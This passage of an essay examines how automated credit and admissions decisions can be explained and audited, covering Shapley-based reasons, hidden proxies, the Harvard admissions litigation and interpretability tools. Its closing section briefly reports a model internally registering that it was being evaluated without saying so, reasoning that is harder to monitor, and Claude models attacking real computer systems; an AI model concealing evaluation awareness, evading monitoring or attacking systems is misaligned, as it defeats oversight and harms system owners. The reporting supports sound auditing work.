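The shares always add up to the difference between the two scores. When the score is a plain sum, the order makes no difference, and each share equals the shortfall. With the average as the reference, the method again gives 10, 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 for the six factors.

The results are less obvious when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The short history is assigned the whole 4 in the half of the orders where it comes after utilisation, and nothing in the half where it comes before, so its share is the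 average, 2.

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| High utilisation | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Delinquency | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 9.5 | 13.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant's log-odds were 3.5 above the lender's limit, correcting either the short history or the utilisation would have reversed the refusal, so both factors were decisive. The notice would omit both and list two factors that were not decisive. If the utilisation figure were a clerical error, the applicant would have no particular reason to check it. A notice with four reasons could list every factor in this example, but the same omission can occur in a model with more factors.

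Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has its own problems. Those effects add up to 13.5, more than the 9.5 there is to explain, because they count the joint effect twice. The ranking also fails in the opposite situation, where a penalty applies if either of two problems is present. Correcting one problem then changes nothing, so neither would count in the ranking, just as each of the hiker's two storm forecasts seemed not to matter. Shapley values handle that case sensibly by giving each problem half the penalty. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a lender has to justify its ranking by the purpose of the notice, but they do not choose between the rankings.

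The choice of reference is just as open as it was with the six factors. The Wells Fargo researchers discussed several, and in their illustration they used someone at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone close to the pass mark, since a refused applicant wants to know what separated them from people who qualified. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that when the shares add up exactly, they account for the chosen comparison but do not show that it was the right one.

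### Factors that overlap

Correlation between factors can remove a reason from the list without changing any decision. Suppose an applicant is 12 points short on a score's single factor for irregular income, and 7, 6, 5 and 4.5 points short on other factors. Irregular income heads the list. The lender then replaces that factor with three that almost always rise and fall together: months in the job, gaps between paydays, and swings in monthly deposits. The applicant is 4 points short on each, so the total is unchanged. But the top four reasons are now the shortfalls of 7, 6, 5 and 4.5, and irregular income no longer appears in the notice.

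Shapley values computed for each factor separately would do the same, because each of the three would receive 4. One remedy is to group related factors and calculate a share for the group, as the Wells Fargo method does with measures of credit history. But somebody has to choose the groups, and a group may be too broad to be useful. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that a large share for "revolving credit", the kind used on credit cards, does not distinguish a high balance from a low limit. When factors interact, a group's share may also differ from the sum of its members' shares, so a lender can't always calculate it from results it already has.

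Another version of the Shapley value can attribute part of a score to a factor that the model never used. It averages over the values that the unknown factors take among people who match the applicant on the known ones, whereas baseline Shapley sets the unknown factors to a reference value. Suppose that two factors are exact copies and that the model uses only the first, which has an effect of 6. Knowing either factor reveals the whole effect, so this version gives each 3. Baseline Shapley gives 6 to the first and 0 to the second. That is clearly better for a credit notice, since lenders may list only factors that they actually scored.

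### Methods that disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six popular methods for ranking the features behind a model's output, using data that included records of German credit applicants. The methods often differed in which features they ranked highest and in what order. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements in their own work, and many had no principled way to resolve them.

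Some of this disagreement is of the same kind as the one between the average and the maximum. Measuring how the score would respond to a tiny change is different from comparing the applicant with a reference, so both methods can be right. Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of which explanation reflects the model most accurately also give conflicting results.

An invented example shows how two common tests can conflict. A model adds a penalty of 4 if an applicant has a short credit history, high debts, or both, and a penalty of 3 for a missed payment. An applicant with all three problems gets a penalty of 7. Two possible explanations each give one reason.

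| | "Short credit history" | "Missed payment" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if only the named problem remains | 4 | 3 |
| Penalty if only the named problem is removed | 7 | 4 |

One test, *sufficiency*, measures how much of the result the named reason can produce by itself, and the short history scores higher on it. The other, *comprehensiveness*, measures how much the result falls when the named reason is removed. The missed payment scores higher on that test, because the high debts would keep the first penalty in place even without the short history.

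Some lists are still worse than others, because a reason the model never used would fail both tests. But once several factors are shown to have affected the decision, there may be no answer to which was the principal reason until someone specifies a comparison. In a choice between two hotels, each can be compared with the other, but a refused applicant has no single rival to be compared with.

### Are exact weights worth reporting?

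Even with a plain sum and an agreed reference, the list depends on the weights, and other weights might have served the lender just as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared weights fitted to past cases with equal weights, which treat every factor alike once all of them are in comparable units. When predicting graduate students' grades, equal weights achieved a correlation of 0.60 with the real grades, and fitted weights achieved 0.57 on new cases. For later ratings by the students' teachers, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.38.

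A calculation with three factors shows why weights can matter so little. If the factors are uncorrelated and vary equally, scores that weight them 3, 2 and 1 correlate at 0.93 with scores that weight them equally. If each pair of factors correlates at 0.5, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.98. The two scores would rank applicants in almost the same order, although the first factor has three times the weight of the last in one of them.

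The list of reasons is much more sensitive. One rough way to weight the six factors equally is to rescale each one so that its average is 24.7 points. The applicant's total then falls only from 112 to 110, and the lender still refuses. But the largest shortfalls are now on factors 2, 1, 4 and 6, in that order. Factor 6 has replaced factor 3 by less than a fifth of a point.

So the exact weights describe how this lender reached its decision, but they may be a poor guide to anything else. The lender can defend counting factor 3 against the applicant but may have little evidence for how heavily it counted, just as an Australian judge may have reasons for a heavy sentence but none for eight years instead of seven. This makes no difference to the outcome for an applicant 36 points below the average, but it could change the outcome for someone one point below the pass mark, because another set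 of weights that predicts repayment equally well might have produced an approval. That applicant could not learn from a list of four factors how arbitrary the refusal was.

Dawes's results have limits that matter for credit. The decider has to know which factors to include and in which direction each one counts, but in a model with interactions the same factor may count for some applicants and against others. Fitted weights also become more reliable with more data. In Dawes's largest example, which used 861 cases to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients, fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights (0.46 against 0.34). A large lender has far more past loans than that, so it has better grounds for saying that its weights reflect something real.

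### Accurate reasons that mislead

A list of principal reasons can be accurate and still lead an applicant to make a change that doesn't help. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes several ways this can happen. An applicant whose notice lists low income may move to a better-paid job, unaware that the score is also higher for people who have stayed with one employer for a long time, a factor the notice left out. The applicant could then be no better off, despite the raise.

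The direction can also be unclear. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over both newcomers and those who have stayed for five or more. "Length of employment" would then be an accurate reason for refusing someone from either group, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to say whether the time was too short or too long. The third test could be applied to the clearer phrase "too short", because an applicant could at least see why a lender might count a short time in a job against them.

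Barocas and colleagues also worry about the freedom that a partial list gives lenders. Whoever chooses the comparison, the groups and the scale has some control over which reasons appear. When several lists are defensible, a lender can pick the one that is least embarrassing or least likely to provoke a complaint. Every entry will still be accurate, and an applicant who receives only the finished list has no way to notice that the lender chose it for those reasons.

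### An improper factor in sixty pieces

Congress wanted notices partly to discourage discrimination. According to the legislative history quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, creditors will be deterred only if they know they must explain themselves. The requirement works best against a loan officer who turns people away because of their race, because the officer has to admit it, invent another reason or stop.

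A score can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity as a factor if it uses *proxies*, which are other facts that tend to go with ethnicity. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that even rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending.

Suppose the lender in the six-factor example adds 60 minor details, such as where applicants shop and what phone they own, and the applicant falls half a point short on each. Together these shortfalls total 30 points, more than the 29 from the four listed reasons. But no single detail ranks near the top of the list, so the notice would be worded exactly as before. If the details mostly reflect ethnicity, ethnicity may have been the largest influence on the score.

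A detail correlated with ethnicity, such as income, can also help predict repayment, so the correlation alone doesn't show whether the 60 shortfalls reflect ethnicity. One way to find out is to refit the model with ethnicity included, purely as a check. If the shortfalls then shrank from 0.5 to 0.1 points each, about 24 of the 30 points had been standing in for ethnicity. If they stayed at 0.5, the details were predicting repayment in their own right. An applicant can't run this check from one refusal, because it requires the records of many applicants, which statistical audits use.

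The lender also could not easily state the problem in the notice, because the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored, and ethnicity was not one of them. This rule keeps lenders from inventing reasons, but it also limits the notice to individual inputs. In the Othello example of the disc on D6, many small rules contributed to a result that was a good reason for the move, whereas here the small contributions have something in common that would be a reason to object to the refusal.

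The law on such cases changed on July 21, 2026. Before then, Regulation B had for decades recognised an *effects test*, under which a neutral practice could be unlawful if it fell more heavily on a protected group and the lender had no adequate business justification. The regulation now states that the Act includes no such test. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* quotes the new commentary, which covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on protected characteristics. A claim under this rule would probably fail if a model picked up 60 proxies from past loans without anyone intending it to.

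In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues that the Act lacks the wording about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change, answers that for 50 years regulators and courts had read the Act as allowing claims based on effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts group filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Claims based on effects remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws.

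The change makes the notices more important, because they are now one of the few things in Regulation B that might reveal unintended discrimination. But they are badly suited for this. In the invented case, everything in the notice is true, and a regulator who checked it against the model would find no fault.

### What the list is for

A lender could reply that this is too much to expect from a one-page letter. On this view, the list is meant to help people correct mistakes and improve their chances of getting credit, and neither purpose requires a full account of the decision. The legislative history partly supports this reading. It mentions applicants who would benefit from learning that they were refused because they had lived in the area only a short time, had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt. The Federal Reserve (1999) also made modest claims for the notices, writing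 that they enable some recipients to remedy credit problems and may help to detect discrimination.

This is a good reply for the six-factor applicant. Four factors account for most of the shortfall, and the applicant can check the records behind each one with little need for the missing weights.

The reply is weaker for applicants who want to improve their chances, because the largest shortfall is often not the easiest to fix. Barocas and colleagues contrast principal reasons with *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change that would have led to approval, such as earning $5,000 more. These are more useful to someone who plans to apply again. But an explanation chosen because it is easy to act on could hide that the decision depended mainly on something the applicant can't change. People who want to improve their chances and people who want to know what the lender held against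 them may need different lists, and a single notice of four reasons may serve neither group well.

With 200 equal factors, neither kind of list would help an applicant improve much, since raising any four factors to the average would recover only 2% of the missing points. A mistake in one small factor would also rarely change the outcome, but a single error can make many factors wrong at once, for example when a credit agency mixes up two people with the same name. To correct an error like that, the applicant most needs to know where the data came from. Lenders already have to name the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a refusal.

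From January 1, 2027, Colorado will go further by requiring banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to give them a way to correct it, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A customer could check two hundred entries for errors, even though that is far too many to understand as reasons, because a person can recognise a debt that isn't theirs without knowing how many points it took off their score.

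## What accountability can demand without a short list of reasons

Rejected applicants to Harvard College received neither the data behind the decision nor the reasons for it. About forty admissions officers read the files, discussed the candidates and voted, and no formula determined the result. In 2014 a group called Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) sued Harvard, alleging that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. Harvard had given no reasons that SFFA could challenge, so the trial depended largely on two economists' statistical models of past decisions.

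### Harvard's ratings

The case went first to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019), whose findings describe the process in detail. A first reader rated each applicant's academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, usually from 1 (the best) to 4. The reader also rated the letters of recommendation and gave an overall rating, but no rating had a fixed weight. A regional subcommittee then recommended candidates, and the full committee decided by majority vote.

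Officers could consider race in the overall rating, which the law then allowed within limits. They testified that they did not use it in the personal rating, which covered qualities such as kindness, courage and leadership.

Among applicants without special connections to Harvard, Asian American and white applicants got in at similar rates. SFFA argued that the Asian American applicants were stronger and should have got in more often. More than 60% of them had one of the two best academic ratings, compared with 46% of white applicants. But only 18% had one of the two best personal ratings, compared with 22.6% of white applicants.

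### Two models of the same decisions

Peter Arcidiacono, SFFA's expert, and David Card, Harvard's, both used logistic regression, which estimates how much each recorded fact raises or lowers the odds of admission when the other facts stay the same. Both models included test scores, grades, type of school and parents' education, but differed in five main ways. Judge Allison Burroughs considered both models defensible and chose between them point by point.

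| | Arcidiacono | Card | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Out | In | Consider both versions |
| Applicants with special connections | Out | In | In |
| Six years of applicants | One model for all | One model per year | One model per year |
| Parents' occupation, intended career, staff interview | Out | In | In |
| Separate effect of race for disadvantaged applicants | In | Out | In |
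| Estimated effect of being Asian American instead of white | Negative, statistically significant | Slightly negative, not significant | Slightly negative, significant only without the personal rating |

The applicants with special connections were recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and people on the dean's or director's interest lists. Harvard admitted 43.6% of them and 5.5% of everyone else. Arcidiacono accepted that the Asian Americans in this group had probably not faced discrimination, so including them would dilute any penalty on the rest. Burroughs answered that applicants with special connections went through the same basic process as everyone else and made up about 30% of admitted students. She also thought it unlikely that Harvard would discriminate only against Asian Americans without such connections.

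The personal rating raised a harder problem. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 applicants have the same grades and activities, but readers give good personal ratings to more applicants in Group 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a good personal rating | 200 | 150 |
| Places for those with a good rating | 40 (20%) | 30 (20%) |
| Places for the rest | 16 (2%) | 17 (2%) |
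| All places | 56 (5.6%) | 47 (4.7%) |

A model that includes the rating shows no difference between the groups, because applicants with the same rating have the same chance. A model without the rating puts Group 2 behind by 0.9 percentage points. If the readers marked Group 2 down out of bias, the first model fails to detect it, but if they saw real differences in the essays, the second model shows a penalty that does not exist. The admissions figures are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which model is right.

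The other evidence was mixed. Harvard's alumni interviewers gave good personal ratings to Asian American and white applicants about equally often, which suggests that the officers may have been biased. But Asian Americans' letters of recommendation were somewhat weaker. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of white applicants had very strong letters, compared with 37% of Asian Americans. The letters were an important source for the personal rating, although they might themselves reflect bias at school.

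Arcidiacono's models also showed an unexplained advantage for Asian Americans in the academic and extracurricular ratings, which he attributed to strengths missing from the data. Missing information might equally explain their disadvantage in the personal rating. Arcidiacono and Kinsler later argued that it could explain little of that disadvantage, because Asian Americans were much stronger on the recorded factors associated with admission, and those factors predicted admission extremely well.

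Burroughs ruled for Harvard but concluded that nobody had fully explained the gap in personal ratings. She thought most of it came from the information Harvard received or from real differences between applicants, though unconscious bias might have had a slight effect.

She also called the estimated effect on admission slight because it was well below one percentage point. But for an applicant with a 5.5% chance, losing half a percentage point reduces that chance by about 9%. Arcidiacono and Kinsler estimate that without the penalty, Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate, which adds about one percentage point to a rate of 5.5%. In their model, including the personal rating removes less than half of the penalty.

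According to Harvard Magazine's *Full Report* (2019), Burroughs gave weight to SFFA's failure to produce a single application showing prejudice. This is good evidence against conscious hostility, which would probably have shown in some reader's comments. It is much weaker evidence against a small unconscious bias, because a slightly low rating looks normal in any one file.

### A ruling on the rule

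The case ended with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023). The majority held that Harvard's admissions programme, and a similar one at the University of North Carolina, violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It did not need to decide which economist was right about the personal rating, because it objected to the universities' openly acknowledged use of race.

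They gave several grounds. Goals such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure. Places were limited, so giving some applicants an advantage because of race put others at a disadvantage. The programmes also relied on stereotypes about how students of one race think, and they had no end point.

Race had no fixed weight in Harvard's admissions decisions, but the trial court found that it was decisive for about 45% of the African American and Hispanic applicants Harvard admitted. This was a statistical estimate, so it showed roughly how many admissions depended on race but not which ones.

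The Supreme Court could therefore reject the rule without knowing why any particular applicant had failed. But banning the open use of race does not stop a reader from unknowingly giving one group lower personal ratings. Universities may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, if it bears on their character or abilities. Readers then have to make much the same judgment as before.

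### Justifying the system

An institution that cannot explain single decisions may still be able to justify how it makes them. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) think we should demand this kind of justification when a model is opaque. They argue that popular explanation tools are meant to give motivating reasons but give justifying reasons at most. One such tool, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum around a single decision. The weights that account for one applicant's refused loan would differ for another applicant, so they do not describe how the lender's model works in general.

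Babic and colleagues would ask instead whether a system distributes its expected benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way. For an algorithm that allocates donated organs, for example, one of the most important questions is whether the resulting allocation is fair. They point out that people trust paracetamol because of the testing and institutions behind it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain.

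This demand suits a bag of heuristics because nobody has to trace what each heuristic contributed. But a good system still makes mistakes, and defending the system as a whole doesn't answer someone whose file contains another person's debts. Babic and colleagues compare their approach to an appeal court, which looks for errors without investigating the trial judge's true motives. However, an appeal court can check the judge's stated reasons, and an opaque model may not provide any.

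One of their examples also shows why explanations matter. They imagine a transparent rule for allocating organs that is fair except that driving a red sports car reduces a patient's chance of fair treatment. They use it to show that understanding a system can lower people's trust in it. But people can object to the part about the car only because they know the rule, and they might never have noticed that part just from seeing who received organs.

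Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), propose asking about the choices behind a model as well as about its workings. People deliberately chose what the model should predict, which data to use and where to set the pass mark, so they can often give short reasons for those choices even if the finished model combines thousands of small contributions. A lender could explain, for example, why it counts a loan as bad after 90 days without payment rather than 30. Those reasons do not reveal what the model learned from the data, and a company may write its records with a future lawsuit in mind, but they give critics something specific to dispute.

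### Testing for an improper factor

Someone who suspects an improper factor can submit the same file twice, changing only that factor. If a model makes the decisions, a tester can do this for thousands of files. The test measures the total effect of the change, so it works even if the effect is spread over many small contributions. Decision A from the first section would flip if changing the recorded ethnicity made 13 supporting factors count against the applicant, although none of the 13 would stand out in a list of reasons.

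Testers should also compare scores, because most decisions are not close. If a model takes 0.3 off the lead of everyone in one group, the outcome changes only for people who would otherwise have led by less than 0.3. A test that counted only changed outcomes might find few and miss an influence that affected every file in the group.

The tester often can't be sure what to change. If the tester changes only the box for ethnicity, the applicant's name, school and essay may still reveal it. If the tester changes those too, the second file may describe a different person with different achievements. An essay about growing up as the child of immigrants has no obvious equivalent for an applicant whose parents were not immigrants. Testers also find only the influences that somebody thought to look for, and few people would think to check whether mentioning a sports car affects the decision.

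The test also works less well on an admissions committee, whose members would remember the first file.

### Auditing results by group

Auditors can compare results across groups without inventing a matching file. In 2020 the philosopher Maya Krishnan argued that people can detect and correct discrimination by looking at the distribution of outcomes, without explaining the model. This comparison can also detect the effect of 60 small proxies for ethnicity that would not appear in any list of principal reasons.

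Detecting small effects requires a lot of data. Suppose a college admits 5.5% of one group and 5.0% of another. In a simple comparison of the two rates, each group needs about 16,000 applicants before the gap is twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. Harvard's data covered roughly 26,000 applicants a year, about a fifth of them Asian American, so one year would not have been enough to detect a gap that small. This was a reason to pool six years of data, as Arcidiacono did, although Card's yearly models allowed for changes in how Harvard made decisions. A small college or lender may never have enough cases to detect such a gap.

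White and Asian American applicants got in at similar rates. The dispute about the personal rating was over which differences between them justified which rates, so more data would not have settled it. An auditor has to answer that question before calling a result fair, and people who answer it differently can read the same figures in opposite ways. The audit also cannot show whether a particular rejected applicant would have got in without the bias.

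### A fresh decision with reasons

People may care less about why the first decision went wrong than about getting a better one. They could therefore have a right to correct the facts and get a new decision from a person who must give reasons. They would not have to prove that the first decider made an error, as they would when appealing a criminal sentence in Australia. This right would work even if the first decision had no reason that could be stated.

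Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) bases this right on *informed self-advocacy*, people's ability to represent their own interests. They use this ability both to remedy past mistakes and unfairness and to pursue their goals within a system of rules. A fresh decision helps with the first, but does little for the second unless the applicant knows in advance what the reviewer will consider, and so which evidence to bring.

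Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, notes that people may contest a decision because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. They can dispute the data once they have seen it, but to dispute the reasoning they need to know what led to the decision, and that may not be available.

The new reasons might not be the real ones either. A reviewer who knows the first result may adopt it and then think of a justification, as people in the choice blindness experiments defended photographs they had not chosen. Hiding the first result from the reviewer would help. But for a college place, the reviewer also has to compare the applicant with others. If the class is full, a successful challenge means adding a place or taking one from somebody else.

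### Fewer factors

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should stop trying to explain opaque models after the fact and use understandable ones for important decisions. If a rule has four factors and published weights, it is easy to give a short, true account of a decision, and an applicant can work through the calculation to find any mistake.

The usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate, is stronger for essays than for credit records. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and Dawes's equal weights also did surprisingly well. But Babic and colleagues point out that a good simple model can be very hard to find, especially for text or images, and sometimes may not exist.

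A simple rule may also change what the institution is deciding. Burroughs found that Asian Americans would probably have got in at a higher rate than white applicants if Harvard had used only academic and extracurricular ratings. Some people would regard that as a fairer result, while Harvard would say that such a rule ignored qualities the university valued. A rule with few factors can also use the wrong ones. The rule about sports cars would be just as objectionable with only three factors, though people would discover it sooner.

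### Liability whatever the reasons

A law could make whoever uses a system pay for the harm its wrong decisions cause, whether or not anyone can explain them. This would prevent an organisation from blaming the model and give it a reason to investigate. The organisation is usually better placed to investigate than the person harmed, because it has the records and can change or withdraw the system.

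The law would still need a way to recognise a wrong decision. This is easy enough when an automated car hits a parked one, but much harder when a lender refuses a loan, because nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. Harvard rejects many capable people because it has too few places, so rejecting a capable applicant is not evidence of a mistake.

Liability also depends on people discovering the harm. If only one wrong refusal in 20 is discovered and the lender pays exactly the loss in that case, it pays on average 5% of the losses its mistakes cause. Larger penalties could make up for this, but they might also lead the lender to stop serving people whose cases are difficult. Liability therefore works better alongside audits, which can reveal harm that individuals cannot see.

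### Whether explanations improve outcomes

Many critics of explanation requirements say that accuracy matters more than explanation. On this view, a patient is better off with a correct diagnosis from an opaque system than with a wrong one that a doctor can explain. Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but replies that a model's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

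In one experiment he describes, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. With this advice, they were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Recruiters given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort to check it.

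These studies show that accurate advice is not enough, but not that explanations solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that showing people which features mattered most has generally brought little or no improvement. He thinks this is because such explanations do not help people understand the system. Only a few studies have found that explanations designed to make the answer easy to check reduce over-reliance and improve performance. Buijsman also accepts that his argument does not apply if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these difficulties.

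The explanations that helped may not have needed to pass all three tests for a statable reason. Carrying the 1, for example, is a good way to check Claude's sum even if Claude did not add that way. Someone checking an answer mainly needs a short consideration that supports it, while someone looking for discrimination needs to know what produced the decision. An institution could therefore give its staff good explanations for checking a model and still have nothing truthful to tell an applicant who suspects bias.

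Buijsman proposes avoiding systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision. A person should make the decision, perhaps with help from an opaque model, and be able to explain it without referring to the model. For example, a model could search a long file for relevant documents instead of recommending a refusal. This division of work is sensible, but the model could still influence the decision by leaving out a document, and the person would not mention the omission when giving their reasons.

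### A double standard for people and machines

Human decisions are often opaque too, so it may be unfair to demand more transparency from machines. In 2019 John Zerilli and three colleagues argued against such a double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They thought that people overestimated how transparent human decisions are, and partly for that reason asked too much of algorithms.

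Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, treats both humans and deep neural networks as systems too complex for anyone to follow step by step. People still explain human decisions by citing beliefs and desires, as in "the judge was lenient because she believed he was remorseful". Zerilli argues that a similar explanation of a machine's decision is often enough to assess whether it was justified, provided the explanation fits how the machine behaves. People already talk about chess programs this way, and can predict many of their moves by assuming that the programs want to win and know the rules.

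The second condition matters because an explanation may fit one decision but fail to predict the next if a model mixes general principles with shortcuts, as Beckmann and Queloz argue. Human explanations can fail in the same way, but the evidence doesn't support treating people as entirely opaque. Participants who had chosen between homes reported the weights they had given different features more accurately than observers who had seen all their choices.

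In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that in some situations, such as automated transport, algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people.

One reason to ask more of machines than of people is that a single model can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only one good applicant in 1,000 is wrongly refused by all three. If they all use the same model, one in 10 is. Human deciders share prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent either.

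Some demands are also easier to meet for a model than for a person. A company can rerun a model on a changed file or switch off one of its parts, which nobody can do to an admissions officer. So it seems reasonable to require more testing of models without requiring a more complete explanation of each decision. The strongest objection is that a strict standard could keep an accurate model out of use and leave the decisions to a less accurate person. This objection matters most when both make the same kind of decision and the person is no easier to question.

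Matthieu Queloz, in *Explainability through Systematicity* (2025), sees explainability as one part of a broader ideal of systematic thought, which is consistent, coherent and comprehensive, and rests on few principles. He argues that how far AI should meet this ideal depends on why people value it in a given setting. Consistency matters a great deal in lending, for instance, because applicants compete under what is supposed to be one policy.

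People can test for some consistency without being given any reasons, by checking whether a model treats two nearly identical files alike. But if the files differ in several ways, someone has to say which differences matter, and the decider may be unable to. The judges in *Wong* faced this difficulty when they rejected a table of expected sentences. Consistency is therefore easier to enforce for small changes to one file than for comparisons between people with very different lives.

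### What interpretability tools can supply

Interpretability researchers can already help meet some of these demands, though mostly without a complete explanation. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering as its main focus in 2025. Anthropic's team has made a similar change.

One new tool can point to a possible improper factor in a decision. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The descriptions sometimes mention traits the model could infer about a user, such as gender or occupation. An auditor could use them to find out that a model had inferred an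 applicant's gender even though the form did not ask for it.

That would still not show that gender affected the decision. The auditor would also have to alter the model's representation of gender and see whether the score changed, as researchers did with the disc colours in Othello. The descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this.

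Gurnee and colleagues have a technique for finding concepts that a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. But if 60 proxies each lower an applicant's score slightly without combining into a concept such as ethnicity, the technique may find nothing. A test of the model's outputs could still reveal the proxies' combined effect.

These tools are becoming more important because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

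Lindsey's team also investigates serious incidents, such as Claude models' attacks on real computer systems, to learn what the model was "thinking" and which parts of its situation influenced it. This can give a useful causal explanation of one important decision, but it takes specialists with full access to the model, so it isn't practical for every refused loan.

Applicants and courts usually have no such access. A lender that rents a model from another company may not have it either, and could then test only the model's inputs and outputs. A law that required internal tests would have to bind the developer as well as the lender. It would also have to make them keep the version of the model that made the decision, because a later version might decide the same case differently.
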